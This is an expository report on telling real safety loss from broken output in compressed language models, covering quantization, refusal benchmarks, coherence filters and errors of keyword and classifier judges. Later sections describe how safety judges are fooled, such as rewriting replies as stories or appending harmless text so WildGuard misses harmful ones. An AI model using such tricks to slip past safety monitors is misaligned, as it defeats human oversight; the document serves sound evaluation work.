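# Telling real safety loss from general output degradation in compressed language models

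## What a safety comparison of a compressed model measures

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the text so far and billions of stored numbers called weights. The weights take up a lot of memory, so people usually compress a model before running it on a phone, a laptop or a modest server. The compressed copy behaves much like the original, but not identically. This matters for safety because developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests and then test the refusals on the original. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the version on people's own devices is usually a 4-bit copy, often one that a third party produced with a single command, and that nobody may have checked whether it still refuses the same requests.

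In a safety comparison, the tester gives the same harmful prompts to a compressed copy of a model and to the original, labels the replies, and compares the rates of each label. In this report, a build is one compressed copy, made by one method at one setting, and the baseline is the original model. If the baseline refuses 90% of the prompts and the build refuses 70%, compression may have removed some of the safety training. The same drop can also come from garbled text, or from refusals worded in a way that the labelling software does not recognise.

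### How compression works

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Developers usually release models with 16 bits per weight. Eight bits allow 256 values, 4 bits allow 16, and 2 bits allow 4. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the simplest 4-bit format in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. It splits the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one step size s for each block, plus a whole number q between −8 and 7 for each weight. When the model runs, the program recovers an approximate weight as s × q. With a step of 0.02, a weight of 0.053 becomes 3 steps, or 0.06, and the difference of 0.007 is rounding error. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the steps about 17 times as wide, which is why 8-bit builds tend to be nearly lossless and 4-bit builds less reliably so. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with roughly 8 billion weights, takes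 up 14.96 GiB at 16 bits, and Kurt's 3-bit versions are 73 to 77% smaller.

GPTQ, which comes up often in this literature, is a procedure for choosing the rounded values. It rounds a layer's weights in sequence, adjusting those not yet rounded so that the layer's output on a few sample texts stays close to the original. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, used it to compress models of about 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits per weight in roughly four hours on one graphics processor.

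AWQ is another such procedure. It uses sample texts to find the roughly 1% of weights that multiply the largest inputs, and scales them up before rounding to make their rounding error proportionally smaller. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, tried doubling these weights in a 3-bit version of the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT-6.7B. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, fell from 23.54 to 11.92, compared with 10.86 for the uncompressed model.

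*QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning compressed models, introduced NF4, a set of sixteen values. Weights cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so NF4 places its values close together there and further apart towards the extremes. The library bitsandbytes applies NF4 to blocks of weights, typically 64 at a time (Basta, 2026, *Towards Green AI*). It also offers an 8-bit scheme, LLM.int8(), that leaves a few outlying columns at 16 bits. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, and its variants have names such as Q8_0 and Q4_K_M. The digit gives the nominal number of bits, K marks a newer family with a more elaborate block structure, and a final S, M or L means small, medium or large. "4-bit" therefore doesn't fully describe a build, because two 4-bit copies of one model can contain quite different rounding errors.

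Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. In the 2:4 pattern that Basta describes, two of every four consecutive weights are zero, which lets suitable hardware run the model faster.

The third form of compression shrinks the key-value cache and leaves the weights unchanged. While a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, known as keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. This cache grows with the length of the text. A system can store it in fewer bits or discard parts of it. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the cache entries for the first four tokens and the most recent 30% of positions and discarded the rest. Their prompts began with safety instructions, continued with 2,048 tokens of harmless filler and ended with a harmful request, so most of the instructions had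 been discarded when the model began to answer.

### How a safety test runs

The tester chooses a set of harmful prompts, lets the model reply to each up to a maximum length, and passes the replies to a judge, either software or a person, that labels them. The rate is the share of replies given a particular label. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran 520 harmful instructions through eight small chat models, each at 16 bits, at 8 bits and in NF4, producing 12,480 replies of up to 64 tokens. The corrected version of their judge searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and found them in 58.0% of the 16-bit replies and 53.3% of the NF4 replies. The shift is the compressed build's rate minus the baseline's on the same prompts, here −4.7 percentage points.

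Many studies instead report an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts whose replies the judge counts as safety failures. One study may count every reply that is not a refusal, while another counts only replies that contain usable harmful content, so the same replies can produce very different rates.

Five prompt sets appear again and again:

- AdvBench has 520 short, direct harmful instructions, and it is the set that Abbas and colleagues used.
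- HarmBench is a standardised collection of harmful prompts that comes with its own trained judge.
- SORRY-Bench covers more categories of harmful request than AdvBench and also supplies a judge.
- WildJailbreak wraps harmful requests in jailbreaks, tactics that people have used to get round a model's refusals, and its evaluation set includes 210 harmless requests written in the same style.
- XSTest has 250 safe prompts, many of which look dangerous on the surface, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

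The harmless prompts in the last two sets are there to measure over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the model ought to answer.

Automatic judges come in three kinds. A keyword detector counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". It takes almost no compute to run, but it doesn't assess the rest of the reply. A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples. Examples include HarmBench's classifier, built on Llama-2-13B, Meta's Llama Guard, and WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model that labels refusal and harmfulness separately. A prompted language model is an ordinary chat model given written instructions for labelling. Kaya gave one the request and the full reply and had it label the reply as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent.

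The list of labels matters as much as the kind of judge. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, also used a prompted model as a judge, but its only refusal labels were "refusal" and "compliance", so it would have to label a page of repeated syllables as one or the other.

### Why the score can change

Suppose a keyword detector checks replies to 100 harmful prompts and finds 90 refusals in the baseline and 70 in each of three builds. The numbers below are invented. A soft refusal gives no help but uses none of the stock refusal phrases. Harmful compliance is a coherent reply that provides some or all of what was requested. An incoherent reply is too broken, repetitive or off-topic to count as either refusing or complying.

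| Replies to 100 harmful prompts | Baseline | Build A | Build B | Build C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a stock phrase | 90 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Soft refusal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Harmful compliance | 8 | 28 | 5 | 8 |
| Incoherent reply | 0 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Refusal rate the detector reports | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If a study counts every response without a detected refusal as a successful attack, its attack success rate rises from 10% to 30% for all three builds, but only build A has become more dangerous. Build B gives less help with harmful requests than the baseline because it has partly lost the ability to write. Build C refuses exactly as often as before, but with new wording that the study fails to detect.

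When a real compressed model refuses less often, the drop usually has more than one component. Abbas and colleagues used human labels to break down their 4.7-point fall in refusal rate. About 2.6 points came from harmful compliance and 1.0 point from replies that neither refused nor did harm. The remaining 1.1 points were detector error, where the detector missed replies that people would still have called refusals.

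Incoherence can account for much more than that in heavily compressed models. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists labeled replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 2-bit build of it. Safe replies fell from 90.59% to 78.81% in the 2-bit build, while unsafe replies rose from 7.36% to 13.45% and gibberish or repetition rose from 0.69% to 6.28%. Unsafe content therefore accounted for roughly half of the nearly 12-point drop in safe replies, and broken text for almost all the rest. The share can also be small. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a study of refusal mechanisms rather than compression, two human raters reviewed 67 replies that a judge had flagged as successful attacks and agreed that only 4 were incoherent. No standard discount applies, so the tester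 has to read the replies.

Build C is an example of judge error that changes with compression. Abbas and colleagues write the measured change as the true change plus the change in the instrument's error. The second term is the main concern. Suppose a detector misses one refusal in ten in both the baseline and the compressed build. A true fall from 90% to 70% then appears as a fall from 81% to 63%, which is slightly too small but in the right direction. In the invented table, the baseline and build C each refuse 92 times, but the detector misses 2 of the baseline's refusals and 22 of build C's, creating a false 20-point loss. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. With the compressed cache, refusal measured by keyword detection dropped from 98.0% to 80.5%, while refusal measured by HarmBench's classifier on the same replies went from 99.0% to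 99.5%.

A table of replies to harmful prompts cannot show everything. A build may have become more or less willing to refuse in general, with no change in how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of safety behaviour across models, makes the general point that refusal frequency alone cannot separate a well-calibrated model from one that is safe because it refuses too much. Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, down from 45.0% in the baseline. That looks like an improvement until one sees the harmless requests in the same style, which the build refused 5.7 points more often. (This second comparison was exploratory, so it carries less weight.)

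A safety comparison also picks up the effects of chance and of the test's settings. A tiny change in the weights can alter an early word, and the rest of the reply depends on that word. Kaya measured this effect with a null build, a nearly lossless copy whose labels should stay the same. The test started each reply with a few words of compliance and let the model continue. Across three models, 8-bit builds received a different label from the baseline on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, yet none of the overall rates moved by more than 1.2 points. The share of prompts whose label changes, in either direction, is called churn, and high churn does not prove that the overall rate has shifted. The order of the prompts can also matter. When Abbas and colleagues reran the 8-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B with the same 520 prompts grouped into different batches, 35 refusal labels changed, compared with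 one at 16 bits.

### What depends on the answer

Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B predicted ordinary text so badly that it was useless for any purpose, and storing some layers at 6 bits did not fix it. A build this broken needs to be replaced, because more safety training would not help. The failure is easy to detect with any test of general quality.

An unsafe build can pass those tests. In Kadadekar's comparison, the AWQ build of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a refusal rate on harmful requests 61.8 points lower than its baseline's, but its BERTScore, which measures how closely a text matches a reference answer, was 8.3 points higher. Someone who screened for quality first would probably have approved it. A build like this needs a different compression method, more bits or repaired safety training, and then another safety test.

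If the build is merely mismeasured, the judge needs fixing. Recompressing the model would take time and might produce a worse copy. Treating build A as build C is the more serious mistake, because it releases a harmful model, while treating C as A wastes a sound one.

Most of the evidence comes from models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Abbas and colleagues tested models of up to 1.7 billion, Kaya's three models have 3 to 4 billion, and Kadadekar's largest are in the 7-billion class. Even at these sizes, published audits disagree about the direction of compression's effect on safety. GPTQ has worked on models more than twenty times as large since 2022, but Frantar and colleagues judged the results by text prediction and standard task scores, which don't measure refusal. It is also unknown, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, whether judge error shrinks as models grow.

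## Separating broken replies from refusals and compliance

Broken text needs its own label because counting it as refusal or compliance distorts a safety comparison. Four classes are enough for most comparisons of a build with its baseline: refusal (including soft refusals), harmful compliance, incoherent, and coherent but neither. The last class covers readable, on-topic replies that neither refuse nor supply anything harmful, such as an explanation of what phishing is when the request was for a phishing email.

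Treating every reply that isn't harmful as a refusal, with no separate class for broken replies, can mislabel many replies. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, the refusal detector and the harm classifier disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 replies to harmful prompts. In 92% of those disagreements, the classifier rated the reply safe but the detector found no explicit refusal. These replies, nearly one in ten of the total, could be soft refusals, harmless answers or broken text.

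Some replies show signs of both refusal and compliance, so the tester needs a rule for them before labelling starts. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, counts a safety disclaimer followed by real instructions as compliance. A refusal that adds only harmless alternatives remains a refusal. The same approach works for text that breaks down halfway, if the tester labels the readable part first. Working instructions that turn into repetition are harmful compliance, and "I can't help with that" written forty times is a refusal. A reply should go into the incoherent class only if its readable part shows neither refusal nor compliance.

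Published labeling schemes often merge some of these classes. Kaya's "not complying" label covers both refusals and readable replies that neither refuse nor comply. That is enough to measure harmful output, but not to calculate a refusal rate.

### What a two-way label does with broken text

Studies whose judge has only two labels differ on which one they give broken text. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), a paper on altering a model's internal state as it writes, groups broken text with refusals. Its judge gives a 0 if the model refuses or if the output is collapsed or repetitive, and a 1 only for usable help. *SafeCoT* (2025), on models that read images as well as text, labels any statement that doesn't convey a refusal or an inability to answer as "accept", so broken text counts as compliance.

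For build B in the previous section's invented table, compliance falls from the baseline's 8% to 5% under the first rubric. Under the second, which also counts the 23 incoherent replies as compliance, the same replies produce a rise to 28%.

A third label helps only if it is meant for broken text. The judge in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* chooses between refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, so gibberish fits none of the labels. Combining the results can also erase the distinctions that good labels make. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, has separate labels for gibberish and for gibberish mixed with harmful content, but counts every reply not labelled safe and coherent as a failure. That suits a study of reliability under repeated use, but as a measure of harm it would make a compressed model that produces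 gibberish look dangerous.

### Coherence filters and their errors

A person can read a few hundred replies, but for thousands, testers usually rely on a coherence filter, a rule or model that marks incoherent replies before anyone scores safety. The filters below are listed from least to most computation required.

The simplest check for broken replies is a minimum length. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a test of jailbreaks in 18 languages, discards replies of under 20 characters. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) sets the minimum at three words. Either rule catches empty replies and the single-character answers that *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found in models overtrained on multiple-choice tests. But the 20-character rule also discards valid refusals such as "I can't do that.", which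 has 16 characters. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), a study of steering models through single neurons, warns that length should never be the only check, because it removes short correct answers and can reward long repetition.

Repetition is another sign of a broken reply. *Retokenization* flags a reply when distinct words make up less than 20% of the total, or when the reply is long and a compression program can shrink it to under a fifth of its size. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) measures repeated three-word sequences. If a reply contains N such sequences and U of them are different, the repeated share is (N − U) / N, and the paper calls the reply incoherent when this share exceeds 30%.

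The table applies four thresholds to invented replies. The list has ten six-word warnings of the form "You should never share your password", each with a different last word. The sentence in the third row has 20 words, all different.

| Reply | Under 20 characters | Under 20% distinct words | Under 30% distinct words | Over 30% repeated three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't do that." | removed | kept | kept | kept |
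| List of ten similar warnings | kept | kept (25%) | removed (25%) | removed (47%) |
| One sentence written three times | kept | kept (33%) | kept (33%) | removed (66%) |
| Sixty different words in random order | kept | kept | kept | kept |

A good filter would keep the first two replies and remove the last two, but none of these filters does both. The three-word check comes closest to catching the loop, but it also removes the readable list. None of the filters catches the scrambled words, because scrambled text doesn't have to repeat anything.

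The rule's accuracy also depends on reply length. The looping sentence falls below 20% distinct words only at its sixth repetition, after 120 words, so the rule would never flag it in a test that stops at 64 tokens, as the one by Abbas and colleagues did. The rule can also wrongly flag long, healthy replies, since common words and phrases recur. A check that requires a fixed number of repeats can miss longer loops. In *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), such a filter caught 68% of 50 looping outputs when it checked for repeated three-word sequences and 36% when it checked for seven-word ones.

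Two sensible thresholds can therefore classify the same reply differently. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* used two screens in different parts of one project. The first flagged a reply if a single token made up over 40% of it or if fewer than 30% of its tokens were distinct. The second flagged a reply if fewer than half of its two-word sequences were distinct or if a single word made up over 30% of it. The sentence written three times passes the first screen (counting each word as one token) but fails the second, because only 34% of its two-word sequences are distinct. The researchers compared the two definitions only late in the work.

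Script and language checks look for a different kind of damage. Besides short replies, Ifebi and colleagues discard those in neither English nor the language of the prompt, those whose language the detection software identifies with confidence below 0.3, and those scoring below 0.8 for valid characters. This catches corrupted characters and sudden switches of language. It also removes a clear, harmful answer in an unexpected language, and it keeps an English sentence that repeats forever. Almost all their replies passed, which they take as confirmation that their attack success rates reflect real safety failures. The filter can't fully support that conclusion, because it doesn't test for repetition or sense, and their success rate counts any surviving reply that the judge doesn't call a refusal. (Word counts bring their own trouble across scripts. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words,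 so a simple counter may treat a whole sentence as one word.)

A perplexity check measures how predictable a reply is to a language model. *Refusal Localizes* requires a perplexity below 50 under the original model, which means the model was on average more certain of each token than if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. Scrambled words fail this check, but loops tend to pass because repeated text is easy to predict. *Leverage Is Not Reach* describes both kinds of collapse and prefers counting distinct two-word sequences because perplexity can miss loops. Unusual but readable text, such as a list of rare names, may also fail a perplexity check. Scoring with the original model favors its own replies over the compressed model's, so a third model is fairer.

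The last option is to ask a language model whether the reply makes sense. This is the only filter here that can recognise a fluent reply to the wrong question, and it should handle short refusals and repetitive lists better than counting does. Researchers still have to choose a cut-off. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, has a judge score coherence from 0 to 100 and counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores at least 50. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) excludes scores of 50 or less, and in one set of experiments raises the cut-off to 99. The two studies therefore treat a score of exactly 50 differently, which could matter because judges tend to give round numbers. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different values for its alignment scores. A judge may also refuse to label a reply. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge's own safety training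 stopped it from labelling 34 of 800 replies, so people had to label them.

The tester should first run any filter on the baseline, where most flagged replies are likely to be false alarms. Someone should then read a sample of the replies it kept and removed from both models. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026), which altered internal features of the model Gemma-2-9B, includes such a check. All 30 sampled replies that the automatic labels called unsafe and incoherent were broken. Of 30 labeled unsafe and coherent in one condition, 25 were harmful compliance. With one annotator and samples this small, the true error rates could be several points higher, and a filter that works on one kind of damage may do worse on another.

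Counting broken replies as successful attacks can greatly inflate the attack success rate. *Retokenization* found a 19.0% rate in one fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B without any attack, because Llama Guard had judged many broken replies unsafe. The rate fell to 0.5% once the study stopped counting those replies as successes.

### Worked example: Qwen3-1.7B at 4 bits

Agnihotri and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and several compressed copies on 450 requests from SORRY-Bench. A judge decided whether each reply fulfilled the request. The 16-bit model fulfilled 255 requests and the 4-bit build, which they call INT4, fulfilled 349, an increase of 20.9 percentage points. Taken alone, that increase looks like a serious loss of safety.

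The three-word repetition check flagged 14 SORRY-Bench replies at 16 bits and 189 in the INT4 build. When asked for the meanest possible insult, the INT4 build kept repeating itself about not "insinuating" anyone. Multiple-choice tests showed little of this degradation because they score the probability of given answers and don't require the model to write. Accuracy fell only from 50.4% to 47.8% on a social-bias test and rose on a truthfulness test.

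The paper reports fulfilled and incoherent replies in separate tables, without the number that were both. If both tables cover the same 450 replies, their totals limit how large that overlap can be. The INT4 build gave 349 fulfilled and 189 incoherent replies, which add up to 538, or 88 more than the number of replies. Between 88 and 189 replies were therefore both fulfilled and incoherent, which leaves 160 to 261 coherent fulfilments. At 16 bits the overlap is between 0 and 14, which leaves 241 to 255.

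Coherent fulfilment could have fallen by as many as 95 replies, from 255 to 160, or risen by as many as 20, from 241 to 261. As a share of all 450 prompts, that is a change of between −21.1 and +4.4 percentage points, so coherent fulfilment cannot account for most of the apparent 20.9-point increase.

Dividing fulfilments by coherent replies gives a different answer. The baseline produced 450 − 14 = 436 coherent replies and the INT4 build produced 450 − 189 = 261. The share of these that fulfilled the request was at most 255/436 (58.5%) for the baseline and at least 160/261 (61.3%) for the build. The share therefore rose by at least 2.8 points, even if the number of coherent fulfilments fell by 95.

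| Build | Judged fulfilled | Incoherent | Coherent and fulfilled | Share of all 450 prompts | Share of coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit baseline | 255 | 14 | 241 to 255 | 53.6% to 56.7% | 55.3% to 58.5% |
| AWQ | 271 | 34 | 237 to 271 | 52.7% to 60.2% | 57.0% to 65.1% |
| INT4 | 349 | 189 | 160 to 261 | 35.6% to 58.0% | 61.3% to 100% |

The share of all prompts measures how often someone who sends these requests to the build gets readable help, and breakdowns lower it because broken text is no use to anyone. The share of coherent replies measures how often the build helps when its reply is readable. This second share is useful to someone who plans to repair the build's writing, for instance by changing a setting, and wants a hint of how it would then behave. For the AWQ build, the ranges overlap on both measures, so the published totals don't show whether compliance rose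 or fell.

These limits assume that both sets of labels are correct. Some of the 189 flagged replies may be readable lists, and the check may have missed some scrambled replies. The limits also don't account for chance. With 436 and 261 replies, a 2.8-point difference is smaller than its standard error of nearly 4 points. Anyone with the labelled replies could replace the ranges with exact figures in a minute by counting the replies that were both fulfilled and incoherent.

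### The opposite case: Gemma-7B

A broken compressed model can also look harmless. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) compressed Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct with SmoothQuant, which stores the model's weights and intermediate values in 8 bits. They tested it on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in several languages, with three replies to each prompt. Their judge labelled a reply invalid if it wasn't a natural sentence or was unrelated to the request.

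In English, 92.9% of the baseline's replies were safe, 6.9% were unsafe and 0.2% were invalid. For the SmoothQuant build, 99.8% were invalid and none were classed as safe or unsafe. On two other sets of harmful prompts, where the scoring had no invalid class, the same build had an attack success rate of 100%. It was therefore either the safest or the most dangerous model in the study, depending on the metric, although it could hardly write. Al Hakim and colleagues reported the failure and left the build out of their later analyses. Kaya did the same with the broken GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B. Leaving out a build that has failed completely is reasonable, provided the paper reports it.

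Partial failures are harder to interpret. In Korean, 58.1% of the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies were already invalid, and GPTQ raised this to 72.2%. Unsafe replies fell from 26.3% to 20.5% of all replies, but safe replies fell more, from 15.2% to 6.9%, so the unsafe share of valid replies rose from 63.4% to 74.9%. In Arabic, the AWQ build of the same model improved on both measures, with unsafe replies falling from 21.4% to 11.1% of all replies and from 40.2% to 31.1% of valid ones. The Korean figures varied a lot between the three runs (the baseline's invalid rate had a standard deviation of 13 points), so they show how the two measures can move in opposite directions but are weak evidence about GPTQ itself.

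### The prompts that survive filtering

Dropping incoherent replies changes which prompts the comparison covers. The compressed model and the baseline break down on different prompts, so a difference between their coherent replies may come from which prompts remain rather than from a difference in safety.

The Qwen3-1.7B totals allow an extreme case in which uneven breakdown alone explains the higher share of coherent replies that fulfil the request. Suppose the baseline fulfilled 255 requests, left 181 unfulfilled in readable text and was incoherent on 14. Suppose also that the INT4 build breaks down on 95 of the first group, 80 of the second and the same 14, and otherwise behaves exactly like the baseline. It then fulfils 160 of the 261 requests it answers coherently. The share rises from 58.5% to 61.3% because the build lost 44% of the unfulfilled requests and only 37% of the fulfilled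 ones, and no request moved from unfulfilled to fulfilled. This case fits every published total if the judge counted all 189 broken replies as fulfilled.

One remedy is to compare the altered and unaltered models only on prompts to which both gave coherent replies. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) matched their training data this way in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, keeping a prompt only if both models' replies passed the filter. For Qwen3-1.7B, the matched set would contain between 247 and 261 of the 450 prompts. Both models would then be compared on the same requests, but the comparison would exclude the other 189 to 203 prompts, which may well be harder.

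Another option is to measure at a setting that produces few broken replies. König and colleagues found that 19% of a Llama-2 model's outputs were degenerate when they weakened its refusals most strongly, and they preferred the estimate from a milder setting, where 1% were. For a compressed model, that would mean also testing a build with slightly more bits. That result would apply only to the larger build, so the smaller one would still need its own test.

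An analysis can also drop refusals from the denominator. *Conditional misalignment* does this when its judge returns "refusal" instead of an alignment score. This is workable for that study, which measures misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but in a comparison on harmful prompts it would remove the refusals the tester wants to count.

### What to report

A comparison should report how many replies fall into each of the four classes for both the build and the baseline, along with the filter's exact rule and the maximum reply length. A four-by-four table showing how many prompts moved from each class to each other class is better still. The comparison should also report harmful compliance as a share of all prompts and as a share of coherent replies, alongside the result on the matched prompts.

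If many replies are incoherent, the tester can also calculate the lowest and highest possible unsafe rates by counting none of them, then all of them, as harmful compliance. For the 2-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the study by Kharinaev and colleagues, the unsafe rate would lie between 13.45% and 19.73%, compared with 7.36% to 8.05% for the original. The smallest possible increase is 5.4 points, so incoherent replies alone can't explain it. The same calculation for the INT4 build of Qwen3-1.7B gives a range from 35.6% to 100%. With 42% of that build's replies flagged as incoherent, the test can't show how it would respond to harmful requests if it could write coherently.

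## How keyword detectors and judge models misread altered replies

After broken text is set aside, the remaining replies are readable, but their wording, length or style may have changed. Developers usually check a judge on one collection of replies, and its error rate can be quite different on another. If the baseline's replies resemble that collection and the compressed model's don't, the judge's errors become part of the measured difference between the two models.

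### Keyword detectors

Some keyword detectors search only the opening of a reply. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four small models and searched the first 300 characters of each reply for 27 phrases. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* used the first 200 characters.

A keyword detector recognizes a refusal only if the reply contains an exact match for a phrase on its list. Dhoka and colleagues found that their detector was missing refusals from Llama-3.2 because that model writes words like "can't" with a curly apostrophe. That mismatch is easy to fix once someone notices it, but detectors also miss soft refusals, which contain no listed phrase. In samples with human labels, detectors found between 36% of refusals (*Beyond a Single Direction*, 2026) and 88% (the corrected detector from Dhoka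 and colleagues).

Both of these detectors would also miss a refusal that came after a long preamble, such as 350 characters about the dangers of the request. Searching the whole reply solves that problem but matches more phrases that aren't refusals, such as "I cannot stress enough how important the temperature is". *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that keyword rules over-counted refusals because otherwise harmless answers contained stock disclaimers.

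Loops usually count as non-refusals, since they rarely contain a listed phrase. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, pushed models towards refusing by altering their internal state, and compared a keyword detector with an independent judge on 160 replies. The two agreed on 78% overall, but on only 60% and 50% at the two strongest settings, where many replies had collapsed into repetition. (There were only about 20 replies per setting, so these figures are rough.)

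Missed refusals distort a comparison between models mainly when the detector misses a different share of them in each model. In *Retokenization*, the detector missed between 7.0% and 30.5% of refusals across differently trained versions of a model, and it missed the largest share where the reported refusal rate was lowest. Part of the reported gap between the versions therefore came from the detector.

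### Soft refusals under cache compression

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest case of this error in a compressed model. When they discarded about 70% of Qwen2.5-3B's key-value cache, its refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts fell from 98.0% to 80.5% as measured by keyword matching, but went from 99.0% to 99.5% as measured by HarmBench's classifier. With a third judge, a small Llama model given HarmBench-style instructions, the rate was 95.0% before and 95.5% after. Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice mathematics questions stayed at 50.0%.

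A person then read 56 replies on which the keyword detector and the classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53. In 51 of those, the model had refused without using any phrase on the detector's list. A second reader labelled 30 of the 56 replies and agreed with the first reader on 28 of them.

Some of these 56 replies came from other runs, because the main comparison could have supplied at most 46 disagreements. With the full cache, the detector found no refusal in 4 replies and the classifier found none in 2, so they disagreed on at most 6. With the compressed cache, the numbers were 39 and 1, so they disagreed on at most 40. The human readings still support the classifier, but 53 out of 56 isn't an error rate for the main comparison alone.

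The gap between the judges also depends heavily on the setting. Each row below gives the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, after cache compression.

| Setting | Keyword detector | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, Qwen2.5-3B, 2,048 tokens of filler | −17.5 | +0.5 |
| No filler | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| 512 tokens of filler | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| No safety instructions in the prompt | −20.0 | −2.0 |
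| SnapKV instead of simple discarding | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Weights also at 4 bits | −11.5 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, weights at 4 bits | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weights at 4 bits | −57.0 | 0.0 |
| Official HarmBench prompts, Qwen2.5-3B | −4.5 | −4.5 |

The gap disappeared with short prompts and with SnapKV, a method that uses the model's attention to choose which cache entries to keep. The gap remained when the safety instructions were removed, so losing those instructions from the cache can't fully explain it. Protecting the first 64 tokens instead of the first four raised keyword refusal from 80.5% to 87.5%, and protecting 128 raised it no further.

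On the official HarmBench prompts, the refusal rate measured by the classifier also fell, from 97.0% to 92.5%, or nine fewer refusals out of 200 replies. The same compression may therefore have caused a real loss of safety on these prompts. A tester who had learned from the main test to dismiss drops in the keyword-based refusal rate as false alarms would have missed this possible loss.

The Llama-3.2-3B row needs caution for a different reason. HarmBench's classifier labels whether a reply carries out the harmful behaviour, so the row's "refusal rate" is the share of replies that don't. That share would include soft refusals, off-topic answers and nonsense, any of which could be part of the 57-point gap.

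### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier handles varied wording better than a phrase list does because it has learned from labelled examples. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on replies to XSTest, WildGuard matched the human label 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%. Classifiers become less reliable when replies differ from their training examples.

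*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, shows how a judge model can misread very short replies. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary tasks and then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. Models trained on multiple-choice or true-or-false questions often answered the harmful prompts with a single letter or word too, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. For example, when one model answered "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, Llama Guard labelled the answer unsafe.

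Training on a multiple-choice science test raised Qwen3-8B's unsafe rate from 6.8% to 35.8%, and Qwen3-4B's from 27.0% to 48.7%. When the researchers read outputs from cases with such large changes, they found incoherent replies and unreliable labels. The models had partly lost the ability to answer in sentences, and this showed up in the scores as lost safety.

Fine-tuning produced these replies, so the percentages can't be applied to compressed models, which more often produce loops or scrambled words. The judge's weakness still applies, because Llama Guard receives only the text and would label a bare "C" the same way whether fine-tuning or compression had produced it.

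Llama Guard also makes mistakes that a coherence filter wouldn't catch. In *Retokenization*, a person read 56 replies that Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe and found 39 cases of harmful compliance, 9 replies that didn't address the request, 7 refusals and 1 broken reply. A coherence filter would have removed only the broken reply, leaving 16 of the 17 false alarms.

Style alone can change a classifier's labels. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as stories. Human labels stayed the same. HarmBench's classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies before the rewrite and 18 after it. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6. Llama Guard's misses fell from 2 to 1, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 9. Rewriting the replies as bullet points slightly improved all the judges' performance.

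Extra text had a stronger effect. When Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless answer after each reply, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful ones. This was a deliberate attack on the judge, but a compressed model could produce something similar by accident if it answers a harmful request and then drifts into unrelated text.

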